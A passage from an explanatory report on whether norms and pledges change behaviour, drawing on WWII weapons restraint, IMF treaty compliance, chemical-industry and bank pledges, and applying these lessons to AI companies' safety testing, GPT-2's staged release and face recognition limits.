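Legro scored the norms on prewar evidence, so wartime conduct could not influence the scores. The submarine rule scored highest. Under a 1936 agreement, a submarine generally could not sink a merchant ship until the passengers, crew and ship's papers were safe, and nearly all the naval powers, including Germany, had accepted this. The ban on gas scored second. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use in war, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it, and Italy had broken it in Ethiopia. The restriction on bombing scored lowest, because governments had never concluded a treaty or agreed on what counted as a military target in a city.

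| Restriction | Strength of the norm before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Strongest | A German submarine sank a passenger liner on the day Britain declared war, and Germany dropped its remaining limits within a year |
| Chemical weapons | Middle | Britain and Germany never used them against each other |
| Bombing of civilians | Weakest | Britain and Germany largely spared each other's cities until May 1940, then gave up restraint |

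The scores correctly predicted that the ban on gas would hold better than the restriction on bombing. But they also predicted that the submarine rule would hold best, and it collapsed first.

Legro found that organizational culture, a military service's beliefs about how it should fight, predicted conduct better. He studied it through prewar plans, regulations and exercises, again to keep the explanation separate from the outcome. German submarine officers had prepared for a war on merchant shipping and wanted the limits removed. The British navy, which thought mainly in terms of battle fleets, kept to the submarine rule for longer. The Royal Air Force had built its doctrine around bombing the enemy's homeland. Gas had little place in the kind of war that either the British or the German army wanted to fight.

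In the V, C and N model, these habits affect how much officers expect to gain from an act and how ready they are to do it. The temptation to break a norm that is strong on paper may therefore be very large in one service and almost absent in another.

The norm against gas may still have mattered by shaping the armies' habits. Price and Tannenwald argue that military organizations often resist new weapons but rarely abstain from them completely. In their view, the stigma turned ordinary reluctance into lasting neglect, which left armies unprepared to use gas when the war came. Several earlier histories also credit legal and moral opposition with keeping gas from becoming a standard weapon. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that officers neglected gas because of the stigma and not because they disliked its logistics. Legro's explanation has the advantage of also covering the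 submarine rule, which had more support among governments and still failed to shape the German submarine service.

### Whether gas was worth using

The simplest rival explanation is that gas was a poor weapon. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in acoup.blog's *Collections* (2020) that modern armies gave it up because it worked badly, not because of moral progress. Armies that survive by moving and staying hidden gain little from it. Price and Tannenwald counter the popular image of gas by citing a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute history, which found that gas posed about the same threat as high explosives and had become less effective since 1918. Troops with masks and training are better protected against gas than against most other weapons.

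Price and Tannenwald reply that militaries often judged gas useful for particular tasks. Their best example comes from the Pacific, where Japanese soldiers defended islands from caves and tunnels. The United States tested how well gas would work against these defenses. Even the most cautious assessors concluded that it would be effective, and some called it the most promising weapon for the task. They made these judgments before any decision to use gas, so the evidence avoids the circular argument about usefulness.

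The claim that gas was useless is therefore too broad. A narrower claim is that gas was of little use against mobile troops with masks but worked well against unprotected people. That would explain why Italy used it in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and Iraq against Iran. Zach Dorfman, interviewed for Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), observed that after 1918 the great powers stopped using gas on each other and weaker peoples became more likely to be its victims.

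Three explanations fit this pattern about equally well. Weaker opponents usually had fewer masks, so gas worked better against them. They also had no gas to retaliate with. And Europeans often thought that the rules of civilized war did not protect these opponents. The first international ban on gas shells, from 1899, bound its signatories only in wars with one another. An Italian newspaper argued in 1935 that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilized nation.

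### Fear of retaliation

There is good evidence that fear of retaliation discouraged gas warfare. A 1949 account by Ochsner attributes Hitler's decision against large-scale gas warfare mainly to fear that the Allies would use gas on Germany. The Japanese army's policy on gas also varied with its likely enemy. According to *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), Emperor Hirohito approved the use of gas in southern China in July 1940. A year later, when the army moved into southern French Indochina, its chief of staff explicitly forbade gas there, presumably because Western powers could reply in kind.

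The United States later tried to extend this protection to China. In *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*, Roosevelt called gas an "inhuman form of warfare" and promised retaliation "in full measure" if Japan continued to use it against the Chinese. The statement both appeals to the norm and makes a threat, so any Japanese restraint that followed would be hard to attribute to either one alone.

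Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation deterred gas attacks in particular so well. Britain and Germany each bombed cities and attacked shipping even though the other could retaliate. Something must have made gas a special threshold, and Price and Tannenwald think it was the stigma.

Another possibility is that gas would have given only a brief advantage if both sides had masks, so even a moderate fear of retaliation could have outweighed it. Bombing and submarine attacks were expected to achieve much more. Price and Tannenwald show that neither the uselessness of gas nor the fear of retaliation explains every case, but the two together might explain the British and German cases.

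This combined explanation fails where gas would have worked and the enemy could not have replied in kind. Price and Tannenwald list the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as conflicts in which armies did not use gas even though they had no retaliation to fear. American forces did use tear gas in Vietnam, so that case concerns only lethal gas. Algeria is also evidence against the idea that the norm protected only "civilized" nations, since colonial attitudes did not lead France to use gas there. Anyone who credits the norm both when armies hold back and when they gas outsiders has to say in advance whom it protects, because otherwise no evidence could count against their explanation.

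The Pacific islands are the best test from the war itself. In a passage quoted in *Ethics and weapons of mass destruction* (2010), the historian Richard Rhodes writes that Washington secretly considered firing gas shells at Iwo Jima from ships offshore. The plan might have saved thousands of lives, the Japanese garrison had little chance of retaliating, and no ratified treaty prohibited using gas, but Roosevelt curtly vetoed the plan.

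Roosevelt's curt veto doesn't show why he refused to allow gas. Germany was still fighting, and American use of gas in the Pacific might have provoked German gas attacks on Britain. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* concludes that American policy mainly reflected the alliance that controlled it. After Germany surrendered, that danger was gone and American officials considered using gas in the planned invasion of Japan, but the war ended first. The veto is better evidence of a norm than the restraint between Britain and Germany, but it would be much stronger evidence with a record of Roosevelt's reasons.

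Ordinary soldiers also distinguished between using gas first and retaliating with it. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyzes a 1944 US military survey of a representative sample of enlisted men in Hawaii. Only 24 percent favored using gas first against Japan, while another 67 percent would have used it only in retaliation. These answers match the rule against first use, but the soldiers may also have wanted to avoid being gassed themselves. Men who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to support its use. Personal experience of a weapon can apparently create an aversion to it even without a diplomatic agreement.

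Violators' excuses can be evidence of a norm's strength even when the norm fails to restrain them. When Germany released chlorine in 1915, it argued that gas was no crueler than blowing men apart with artillery. In the 1920s an American senator opposed the Geneva Protocol by arguing that gas would be kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. But Italy in the 1930s and Iraq in the 1980s did not defend gas as humane. Iraq denied using it until the last year of its war with Iran, then said that it supported the general ban but had a right to defend its territory. Price and Tannenwald take this change as a sign that the norm had grown stronger. Governments that break a rule usually have little reason to praise it unless they expect others to condemn them. In Iraq's case, the prospect of condemnation was not enough to prevent the attacks.

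### Separating the weapon from its effects

A survey experiment can change the weapon while keeping its results the same. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023. The participants imagined that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia, and that the United States was considering a strike on an enemy munitions factory. The survey randomly varied four features of each strike:

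- The target was Chinese or Russian.
- The weapon was cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear.
- The chance of destroying the factory was 65 or 95 percent.
- The attack would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

Each participant saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 to 5, and chose one from each pair. This let the researchers estimate the weapon's effect while holding the stated success rate and casualties constant.

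Participants approved most of cyberattacks, followed by conventional, cluster, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, though the difference between cyber and conventional attacks was not statistically significant. Replacing a conventional weapon with a chemical one lowered approval by 0.73 points. Raising the chance of success from 65 to 95 percent increased approval by only 0.18 points, enough to offset about a quarter of that drop.

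Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support, and participants also ranked casualties above weapon type when asked what had mattered. But raising casualties from "some" to "massive" lowered approval by 0.57 points, less than switching to chemical weapons did.

Expected retaliation doesn't explain the dislike either. About 87 percent of respondents expected a significant counterattack from China after a conventional strike, and about 88 percent expected one after a chemical strike. But the survey did not measure how severe they thought the counterattack would be, and they may have expected a more severe one after a chemical strike.

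Participants may also have ignored some of the figures they were given. Gas kills people but does little damage to buildings, so a 95 percent chance of destroying a factory with it is hard to believe. Participants may have taken "many" deaths to mean a higher number when the weapon was chemical. The results allow a partial check. If assumptions about extra deaths caused the whole gap between chemical and conventional weapons, it should nearly vanish when every strike kills a massive number of people. It did shrink, from 0.83 points at the lowest casualty level to 0.59 at the highest, but most of it remained.

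The experiment therefore weakens the claim that people reject chemical weapons only because they work badly. But it measures what Americans from an online panel thought in 2023, after decades of treaties and condemnation, and can't establish what British or German generals thought in 1940. Earlier surveys also produced different rankings of the weapons. One from 2023 found that Americans disliked chemical weapons more than nuclear ones, perhaps because they associated them with "rogue" states. The nuclear experiments described earlier found people more willing to break the taboo for military success, but most offered fewer alternatives.

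### Norms that failed

Studies of famous taboos also make condemnation look more effective than it is, because researchers usually choose weapons that states condemned and then did not use. Suppose governments condemned ten weapons and used eight of them anyway. A scholar who studied only the other two would find that restraint followed condemnation every time, although the true rate was one in five. The scholar would also need to know how often weapons that nobody condemned went unused. If that rate was also one in five, condemnation made no difference.

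Price and Tannenwald admit that they did not study cases in which no taboo developed. They point out that the armies of the First World War would all have gained from a taboo on machine guns, but none arose. Other weapons were prohibited, but the prohibitions failed. Allison and colleagues mention that a church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but crossbows remained common in European wars. Germany and then its enemies also broke the ban on gas between 1915 and 1918.

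Legro's study is less prone to this bias because it includes two restrictions that broke down. Three norms in one war are still a small sample, and he chose restrictions important enough for governments to negotiate over. A study of AI could take the same precaution by including safety norms that companies ignored and products that they dropped even though nobody had raised a moral objection.

### Scoring an AI norm

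Researchers can apply Legro's measures to the norm that developers should test a powerful model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The scores should come from the norm's wording, age and acceptance, not from how often companies test.

The norm of testing powerful models before release has low to medium specificity. Submarine captains in 1939 had much clearer instructions. Outsiders could identify a company that ran no tests at all, but the norm doesn't specify which models count as powerful, who should test them, how long the tests should take or which results should prevent a release. Safety frameworks fill in some of these details, but each company writes its own.

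Durability is low. The norm became a common public promise among leading companies only in 2023, so it has a shorter history than any of Legro's three norms had in 1939. Concordance is medium, since many of the largest developers have publicly endorsed such testing but disagree on what it requires. Overall, the norm looks weaker than the submarine rule did before the war and somewhat stronger than the restriction on bombing.

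The submarine rule's failure is a reason not to rely on these scores alone. A company's habits may predict its conduct better, and outsiders can look for them before a difficult decision arises. They can check, for example, whether the release schedule leaves time to repeat a failed test, whether testers can delay a launch, and whether managers earn promotion mainly by shipping products. If two companies endorse the same norm but only one lets its testers delay a launch, Legro's findings suggest that the other will be the first to cut testing short when a competitor is about to launch.

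## A currency treaty and a chemical industry pledge as tests of whether signing changes behavior

Nearly all the naval powers had accepted the submarine rule that collapsed in 1939, so their signatures were a poor guide to what they did in the war. But scholars of international law have found that states generally keep the treaties they sign, even when nobody threatens to punish them. This compliance doesn't show that signing changes what states do, because states choose what to write into a treaty and whether to sign it, and either choice can produce high compliance with a treaty that has no effect.

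### Promises that require little

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with little time to rehearse will choose easier music, so the number of mistakes is informative only if she also knows how difficult the pieces were.

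For treaties, the counterpart of musical difficulty is depth, which is how far an agreement requires a state to depart from what it would have done otherwise. If a country was going to cut its tariffs by 4 percent anyway and a treaty requires 5 percent, the depth is one percentage point. Nobody can observe what the country would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at the time of signing or from the trend in the years before. In the V, C and N model, a very shallow commitment forbids only acts that the signatory was not tempted to commit.

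Many well-known treaties were shallow by this standard. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Montreal Protocol required large cuts in chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, but most of the cuts came before states ratified it. This last example is ambiguous because producers may have cut back early in expectation of a treaty.

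Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because the parties gain more by cheating. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation is not enough if the cut is more than about 37 percent. Trade negotiators seem to have understood this, since they strengthened the penalties for violations when they agreed to deeper cuts in the 1990s. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was also ambitious, but violators met little retaliation. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

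The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, shows how a promise that looks demanding can require almost nothing. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, points out that the treaty measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Soon after 1990, the Soviet economy collapsed, and Russian industry collapsed with it. By the time Russia ratified the treaty, this had already reduced its emissions so far that it could comply without changing any of its plans. The same percentage cut would have been much more demanding if measured from the year of ratification.

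Governments can also choose a type of standard that is easy for them to meet. In negotiations over acid rain, the United States argued for a rule based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed. An AI company does the same when it promises to run tests it already runs.

### A pledge with no effect

Even a deep commitment can look effective when it is not, because of who signs it. For example, an industry of 100 firms might draw up a safety pledge. Half the firms are reliable and follow good practice 90 percent of the time, while the other half are lax and follow it 30 percent of the time. Forty reliable firms and ten lax ones sign, and no firm changes its conduct.

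| | Reliable firms | Lax firms | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 40 | 10 | 78% |
| Did not sign | 10 | 40 | 42% |

Signatories comply 36 percentage points more often than other firms, but the pledge caused none of the difference. The gap comes from selection, because reliable firms were more likely to sign. Political scientists say that such an agreement screens its members but does not constrain them. The pledge is still useful to a customer, because a firm that signed is four times as likely to be reliable as lax, and the reverse is true of a firm that did not sign.

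One of the two main ways researchers remove the effect of selection is to compare changes instead of levels. Suppose that safety equipment becomes cheaper in the year of the pledge and every firm's compliance rises by 5 points. Signatories go from 78 to 83 percent, and the other firms go from 42 to 47. Subtracting one change from the other gives the correct estimate of the pledge's effect, zero, whereas the signatories' rise alone would look like a small success.

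This before-and-after comparison with non-signatories assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed. The assumption fails if firms sign when they are already changing. Suppose instead that the ten lax signatories had just hired careful managers, who raised compliance to 90 percent and also liked the idea of a pledge. The signatories' average would rise from 78 to 90 while the others stayed at 42. A researcher using this comparison would wrongly attribute the 12-point rise to the pledge rather than to the new managers.

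The other method, matching, pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that resembles it in every respect thought to matter, then compares their conduct. Here, a reliable signatory and its reliable counterpart both comply 90 percent of the time, so the estimated effect of signing is again zero. But matching works only if the researcher can measure whatever makes a firm reliable. If reliability depends on managers' private convictions, two firms can match on every measured trait and still behave very differently.

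### The currency treaty

Political scientists have debated these methods for years by studying Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Under Article VIII, a government promises not to restrict current payments, such as those for imports or interest on foreign loans. A local company that owes money to a foreign supplier, for example, must be able to obtain the foreign currency to pay.

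A government that is running out of dollars can be strongly tempted to break this promise, because it can save dollars by refusing to sell them to importers. Article VIII is also a convenient test because IMF members can put off accepting it indefinitely, and many have waited decades. The IMF does not reward them for signing or directly punish them for staying out. Once a government has accepted the obligation, it cannot formally withdraw.

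Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, followed 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in about 26 percent of the years observed, compared with about 76 percent for countries that had not signed. Richer countries and those with steadier trade might have restricted payments less anyway, so Simmons controlled for economic growth, the balance of payments, swings in export and import prices, and other pressures. With those controls, a typical country that had not signed had an 87 percent chance of imposing restrictions, compared with 69 percent for a signatory in the same position. The gap was largest, at about 27 points, two years after a country had lifted its last restrictions. After five years it was only about 2 points, because by then hardly any government went back to restrictions, whether it had signed or not.

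Simmons attributes the difference to reputation. Investors and traders expect a government that signs the treaty to comply, so a signatory that breaks it loses more of their trust than a government that never signed.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. IMF officials usually encouraged a government to sign only after it had lifted most of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. After accounting for economic conditions, von Stein found that countries about to sign behaved no differently from those that had already signed. The signatories resembled the lax firms with new managers. A government came to believe in open markets, removed its restrictions, and later signed.

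Nobody can measure such a change of belief directly, so von Stein tried to infer it. Her model estimates whether a country signs and, separately for signatories and others, whether it restricts payments. Some countries sign sooner than their economic situation predicts. If they also restrict payments less than it predicts, some unmeasured trait probably explains both, and the model subtracts that trait's influence from the effect of signing. Von Stein found that this pattern was strong among signatories. The remaining effect of signing was 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost nothing after that.

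### The reply and a later reanalysis

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, object that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Governments that expect to break a promise will mostly avoid making it, but even sincere ones may later face a crisis they did not foresee. The consequences of breaking their word can then still affect what they do. Simmons and Hopkins also argue that good behavior before signing may be an effect of the treaty, if governments remove restrictions because they plan to sign.

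Von Stein had anticipated this second argument. Governments trying to build a reputation would be foolish to damage it right after signing, yet signatories were more likely to restrict payments in later years than in the year they signed. IMF officials also pressed countries to open up first and stressed the legal commitment only later, which is odd if the commitment made them open up. This evidence favors selection but doesn't rule out some anticipation.

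The statistical part of the reply is more damaging to both sides. Simmons and Hopkins show that von Stein's model contains a variable that predicts signing almost perfectly, which makes its estimates unreliable. When they ran the model assuming that unmeasured traits had no effect, the first-year effect of signing rose only from about 10 points to 14, so selection could not explain most of the gap between the two studies. Much of the gap came from how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions. But this also weakens the original result. With von Stein's method, Simmons's model gives an effect of about 12 points for countries one year past their last restrictions, down from 26.

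Simmons and Hopkins then used matching. For each of 66 countries that signed, they took a six-year period with the signing in the fifth year, and searched 1,634 similar periods without a signing for good comparisons. Each pair had the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated chance of signing. They also considered whether a government allowed free movement of capital and belonged to the main trade agreement, as measures of its commitment to open markets. They found matches for between 42 and 47 of the signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the same year and 24.2 percentage points in the year after.

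These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the year after signing runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, and the one for the signing year includes zero. In the matched group, restrictions had barely fallen before signing, from 70.5 to 65.9 percent. The matching therefore seems to have left out many of the early reformers, the countries von Stein was most concerned about.

Matching also can't correct for traits that nobody measured. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, describe a study of whether phone calls persuade Americans to vote. Alan Gerber and Donald Green used matching to compare two groups of people who received no calls, one that had been on a list to be called and one that had not. Turnout still differed by 5.6 percent, which calls can't explain. People who are hard to reach by phone are presumably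 also less likely to vote, and the matching didn't account for this.

Braumoeller and colleagues reanalyzed the Article VIII data with a model that allows for unmeasured traits but makes weaker assumptions than von Stein's about how they work. They found that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 5.9 points among countries that signed and would have lowered it by 10.5 points among those that did not, which suggests that countries stayed out when compliance would have required a bigger change. The effect lasted about a decade, much longer than in either earlier study. But their estimate of how strongly unmeasured traits linked signing to restrictions was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the size of the screening effect remains doubtful.

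| Comparison | How much less likely signatories were to restrict payments |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 50 points |
| Simmons, controlling for economic conditions | 18 points, with a peak of about 27 |
| Von Stein, allowing for unmeasured traits | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, matching | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the next |
| Braumoeller and colleagues, weaker assumptions | 6 points on average, lasting about ten years |

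Even the highest of these estimates accounts for little more than half of the raw gap. Signing Article VIII probably made some governments hold back, but simply comparing signatories with other countries would greatly exaggerate how many.

The voting records and balance sheets in these studies can't show whether a norm was responsible. Investors who avoid a country after its government breaks a promise may disapprove of the breach, which adds to N, or may only expect to lose money there, which adds to C. Simmons found that governments broke the rule more often when their neighbors did. This may be because disapproval weakens when violations are common, or because investors blame a regional crisis rather than the individual government.

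### The chemical industry's pledge

Selection can also run in the opposite direction. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged chemical companies' reputation. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes mandatory for its members. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the program to 1989 and describes it as a reaction to negative public opinion. According to Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed such codes in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

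An accident at one chemical company hurts the reputation of all of them, so the industry had good reason to improve. An individual member had less reason, because it could save money by ignoring the codes and still benefit from the program's good name. In the early years, the association had no explicit sanctions for members who did this. The companies with the worst records also had the most to gain from the reputation that came with membership.

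If lax firms are more likely to sign a pledge, comparing signatories with other firms makes the pledge look worse than it is. Suppose that in the earlier example forty lax firms and ten reliable ones had signed, and that the pledge had raised each signatory's compliance by 10 percentage points. Signatories would comply 52 percent of the time and the other firms 78 percent, so an observer would wrongly think the pledge useless or harmful.

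King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), therefore looked at how fast companies improved as well as how much they polluted. They compared members of the association with other American chemical companies, using the toxic release reports that companies must file with the government. Heavier polluters were more likely to be members, but members also improved more slowly than non-members after the program began. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can take advantage of it.

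A before-and-after comparison of members alone would have made the program look much better. Members did reduce their pollution, but companies outside the program did too. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said that the whole industry had been getting cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

The slower improvement might still have another cause, since large, dirty plants may be harder to clean up whether or not their owners have signed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for this by following individual plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted each plant's membership from the characteristics of its company's other plants, which affect membership because a company joins the program as a whole. They assumed that these characteristics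 don't directly affect the plant's own pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the program, while pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year.

The assumption is questionable because a company's head office may set environmental policy for all its plants. But two studies with different methods both failed to find the improvement the program promised. An increase also has a possible explanation. If membership reassured neighbors, journalists and officials, members would have faced less criticism for polluting, and the pledge would have lowered N instead of raising it.

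The results apply to the program's first decade or so. The industry told the Duke Chronicle that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program that outside parties verify. According to a federal report King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the program achieve its promise. King thinks effective programs usually have impartial checks on compliance and some outside force to discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation. These make a breach more likely to be discovered and to have consequences for the member.

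### Banks and net-zero pledges

Banks have made similar promises about the climate. A bank with a net-zero pledge promises to cut the emissions of the businesses it finances to net zero, usually by 2050, and sets earlier targets for the most polluting sectors. Keeping the pledge could cost the bank a lot, since it might have to turn away profitable borrowers.

Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, studied these pledges using official records of bank lending in Europe. Here too, the worst offenders were more likely to sign: the largest banks and those that already lent most to polluting industries. After signing, they reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted, which they could cite as evidence of keeping their word. But banks without a pledge cut their lending to those sectors by about as much. The estimates were precise enough to rule out signatories having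 cut lending to targeted companies by more than 2.6 percent relative to other banks.

The study also found that companies were no more likely to set their own climate targets after their bank had signed, although banks often say they would rather help polluting customers change than abandon them. The signatories' ratings for environmental and social responsibility nevertheless went up.

This is better evidence that a pledge made little difference than the chemical studies provide, because the researchers could observe individual loans. But it covers only the first few years of promises that run for decades, and it measures only the additional effect of signing, not the effect of the wider expectation that banks should stop financing pollution.

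### When compliance understates a rule's effect

Low compliance can also be misleading. Suppose a treaty requires every country to halve its pollution. One country cuts its pollution by 40 percent, but would have cut it by only 5 percent without the treaty. It has broken the rule, even though the treaty led it to cut pollution by an extra 35 percentage points. Russia was the opposite case under the Kyoto Protocol, because it complied without the treaty changing its behavior much.

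Meyer thinks that low compliance often hides real effects of this kind. Some environmental treaties punish deliberate violations but support governments that try and fall short, which encourages effort even from countries that will miss the target. Governments also sign human rights treaties that they know their country does not yet meet, to put pressure on their successors. A later government may violate such a treaty and still behave better than it would have without it. A violator's behavior should therefore be compared with what it would otherwise have done, as when measuring depth, though this does not make widespread violations a good sign.

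A rule can also affect those who never sign it. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, warns that comparing countries that ratified a treaty with those that did not may underestimate its influence, because the others may adopt its norms too. In the original example of 100 firms, suppose the pledge leads customers to expect better practice from everyone, and every firm's compliance rises by 10 points. Signatories go from 78 to 88 percent and the rest from 42 to 52. A before-and-after comparison with non-signatories gives an effect of zero, just as it did when cheaper equipment had caused the improvement.

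Researchers can't use the figures to tell these two situations apart. They need other evidence, such as whether firms improved before or after the equipment became cheaper, or whether firms also improved in a country where nobody had heard of the pledge. The bank study has this weakness. Banks without a pledge may have cut their lending to polluters because investors and campaigners had come to expect it of all banks, or because coal had become a bad investment.

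This problem is especially acute for AI companies. Only a few build the most advanced models, far too few for the matching that Simmons and Hopkins did with more than a thousand candidate comparisons. They also compete for the same employees and follow each other's policies closely, so a company that has signed nothing may still feel bound by its rivals' promises. Scores for how well companies have kept their 2023 commitments to the White House measure compliance, but not depth (how much the commitments required companies to change) or selection (whether the companies that signed would have acted the same way anyway). Records of what each company did before it signed would help with both. For a company that did not sign, the most useful evidence would be an internal record showing that it added a test or delayed a release because its own staff held it to a competitor's promise.

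## GPT-2 and the sale of face recognition to police

Companies rarely publish internal records of that kind, so outsiders usually have to start by estimating what a company gave up. Two early cases show how to do this. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2, and in June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling face recognition.

### Holding back GPT-2

GPT-2 can write whole pages of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), but published only a smaller version, which was 8 percent of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion of the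 risks.

In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and looking for misuse after each. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | What others could do by then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some researchers had the skills to copy the full model |
| May | 355 million | Selected research partners began to receive the larger versions |
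| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Other developers had released larger models |

By November, withholding GPT-2 no longer did much to limit what others could access. OpenAI still completed its release schedule, to give other developers a full example of a staged release, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

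No established norm required any of this. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and hoped that AI researchers would develop norms for publication. A few groups followed its example. According to OpenAI, the AI company Hugging Face decided not to release a large conversational model, and academic researchers withheld the largest versions of Grover, which writes fake news articles. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21's comparison suggests that developers had begun to judge their releases against a shared standard, though a startup also has commercial reasons to withhold its best model.

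### What GPT-2 could have earned

OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so there are no sales figures to work from. It foresaw uses for GPT-2 such as writing assistants and chatbots, but the full model was unreliable. About half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. A business would have needed staff to check everything the model wrote.

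The temptation also depends on how much more the full model could have earned than the versions already public. Deep TabNine, a tool that completes programmers' code, used GPT-2 by July 2019, before OpenAI had released the two largest versions. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores suggests that OpenAI gave up little by withholding the full model after August, though credibility is not the same as commercial value.

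Lost sales can't explain the decision, because OpenAI usually published its models for free. By withholding the full model, it gave up some goodwill among researchers and whatever they would have built with it. OpenAI still appealed to investors, since Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, before OpenAI released the full model.

OpenAI may instead have withheld GPT-2 to sell it later, but then it probably wouldn't have given the model away after nine months. It may also have wanted publicity, which is harder to rule out because calling a model too dangerous to publish makes it sound impressive. Still, OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, well before it had GPT-2 to promote. As a rough judgment, the record favors real concern over publicity by a factor of two or three. But concern within one company is not a norm, and GPT-2 shows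 only that such concern could outweigh a very small temptation.

### Paid access to GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, without publishing the model itself. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers through an interface, and OpenAI soon began charging them for the results. The company gave three reasons at the time: sales would fund its research, few others could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off customers who misused it.

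The first reason is commercial and the third is about safety, and withholding the model served both. Publishing GPT-3 would have let competitors sell the same service, so OpenAI probably had more to gain by withholding it. Paid access may have made misuse easier to stop, but it also turned a safety practice into a source of revenue. From then on, a company's decision to keep its model private was almost no evidence of a safety norm, because a company with no safety concerns would have done the same.

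Other decisions became more informative, because a company that sells access gives up revenue when it rejects a customer, bans a profitable use or delays the service. This also applies to the limited releases of 2026, in which Anthropic and OpenAI offered Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 only to selected customers, since those customers may still pay.

A restriction that is planned to be temporary is easier to attribute to caution, because a company that intends to give its model away has less reason to protect sales in the meantime. For example, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 and intended to release the model itself later. Someone leaked the model after 12 days.

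Limited access would also be better evidence of caution if someone outside the company chose the early users, because the company could not simply pick its most valuable customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board for this, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

### Three announcements in four days

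In late May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Face recognition was already controversial because studies had found that some systems made more mistakes on people with darker skin. Three large technology companies responded in the second week of June.

IBM went first. On 8 June, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. According to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), IBM had made the decision over several months and would still support existing clients.

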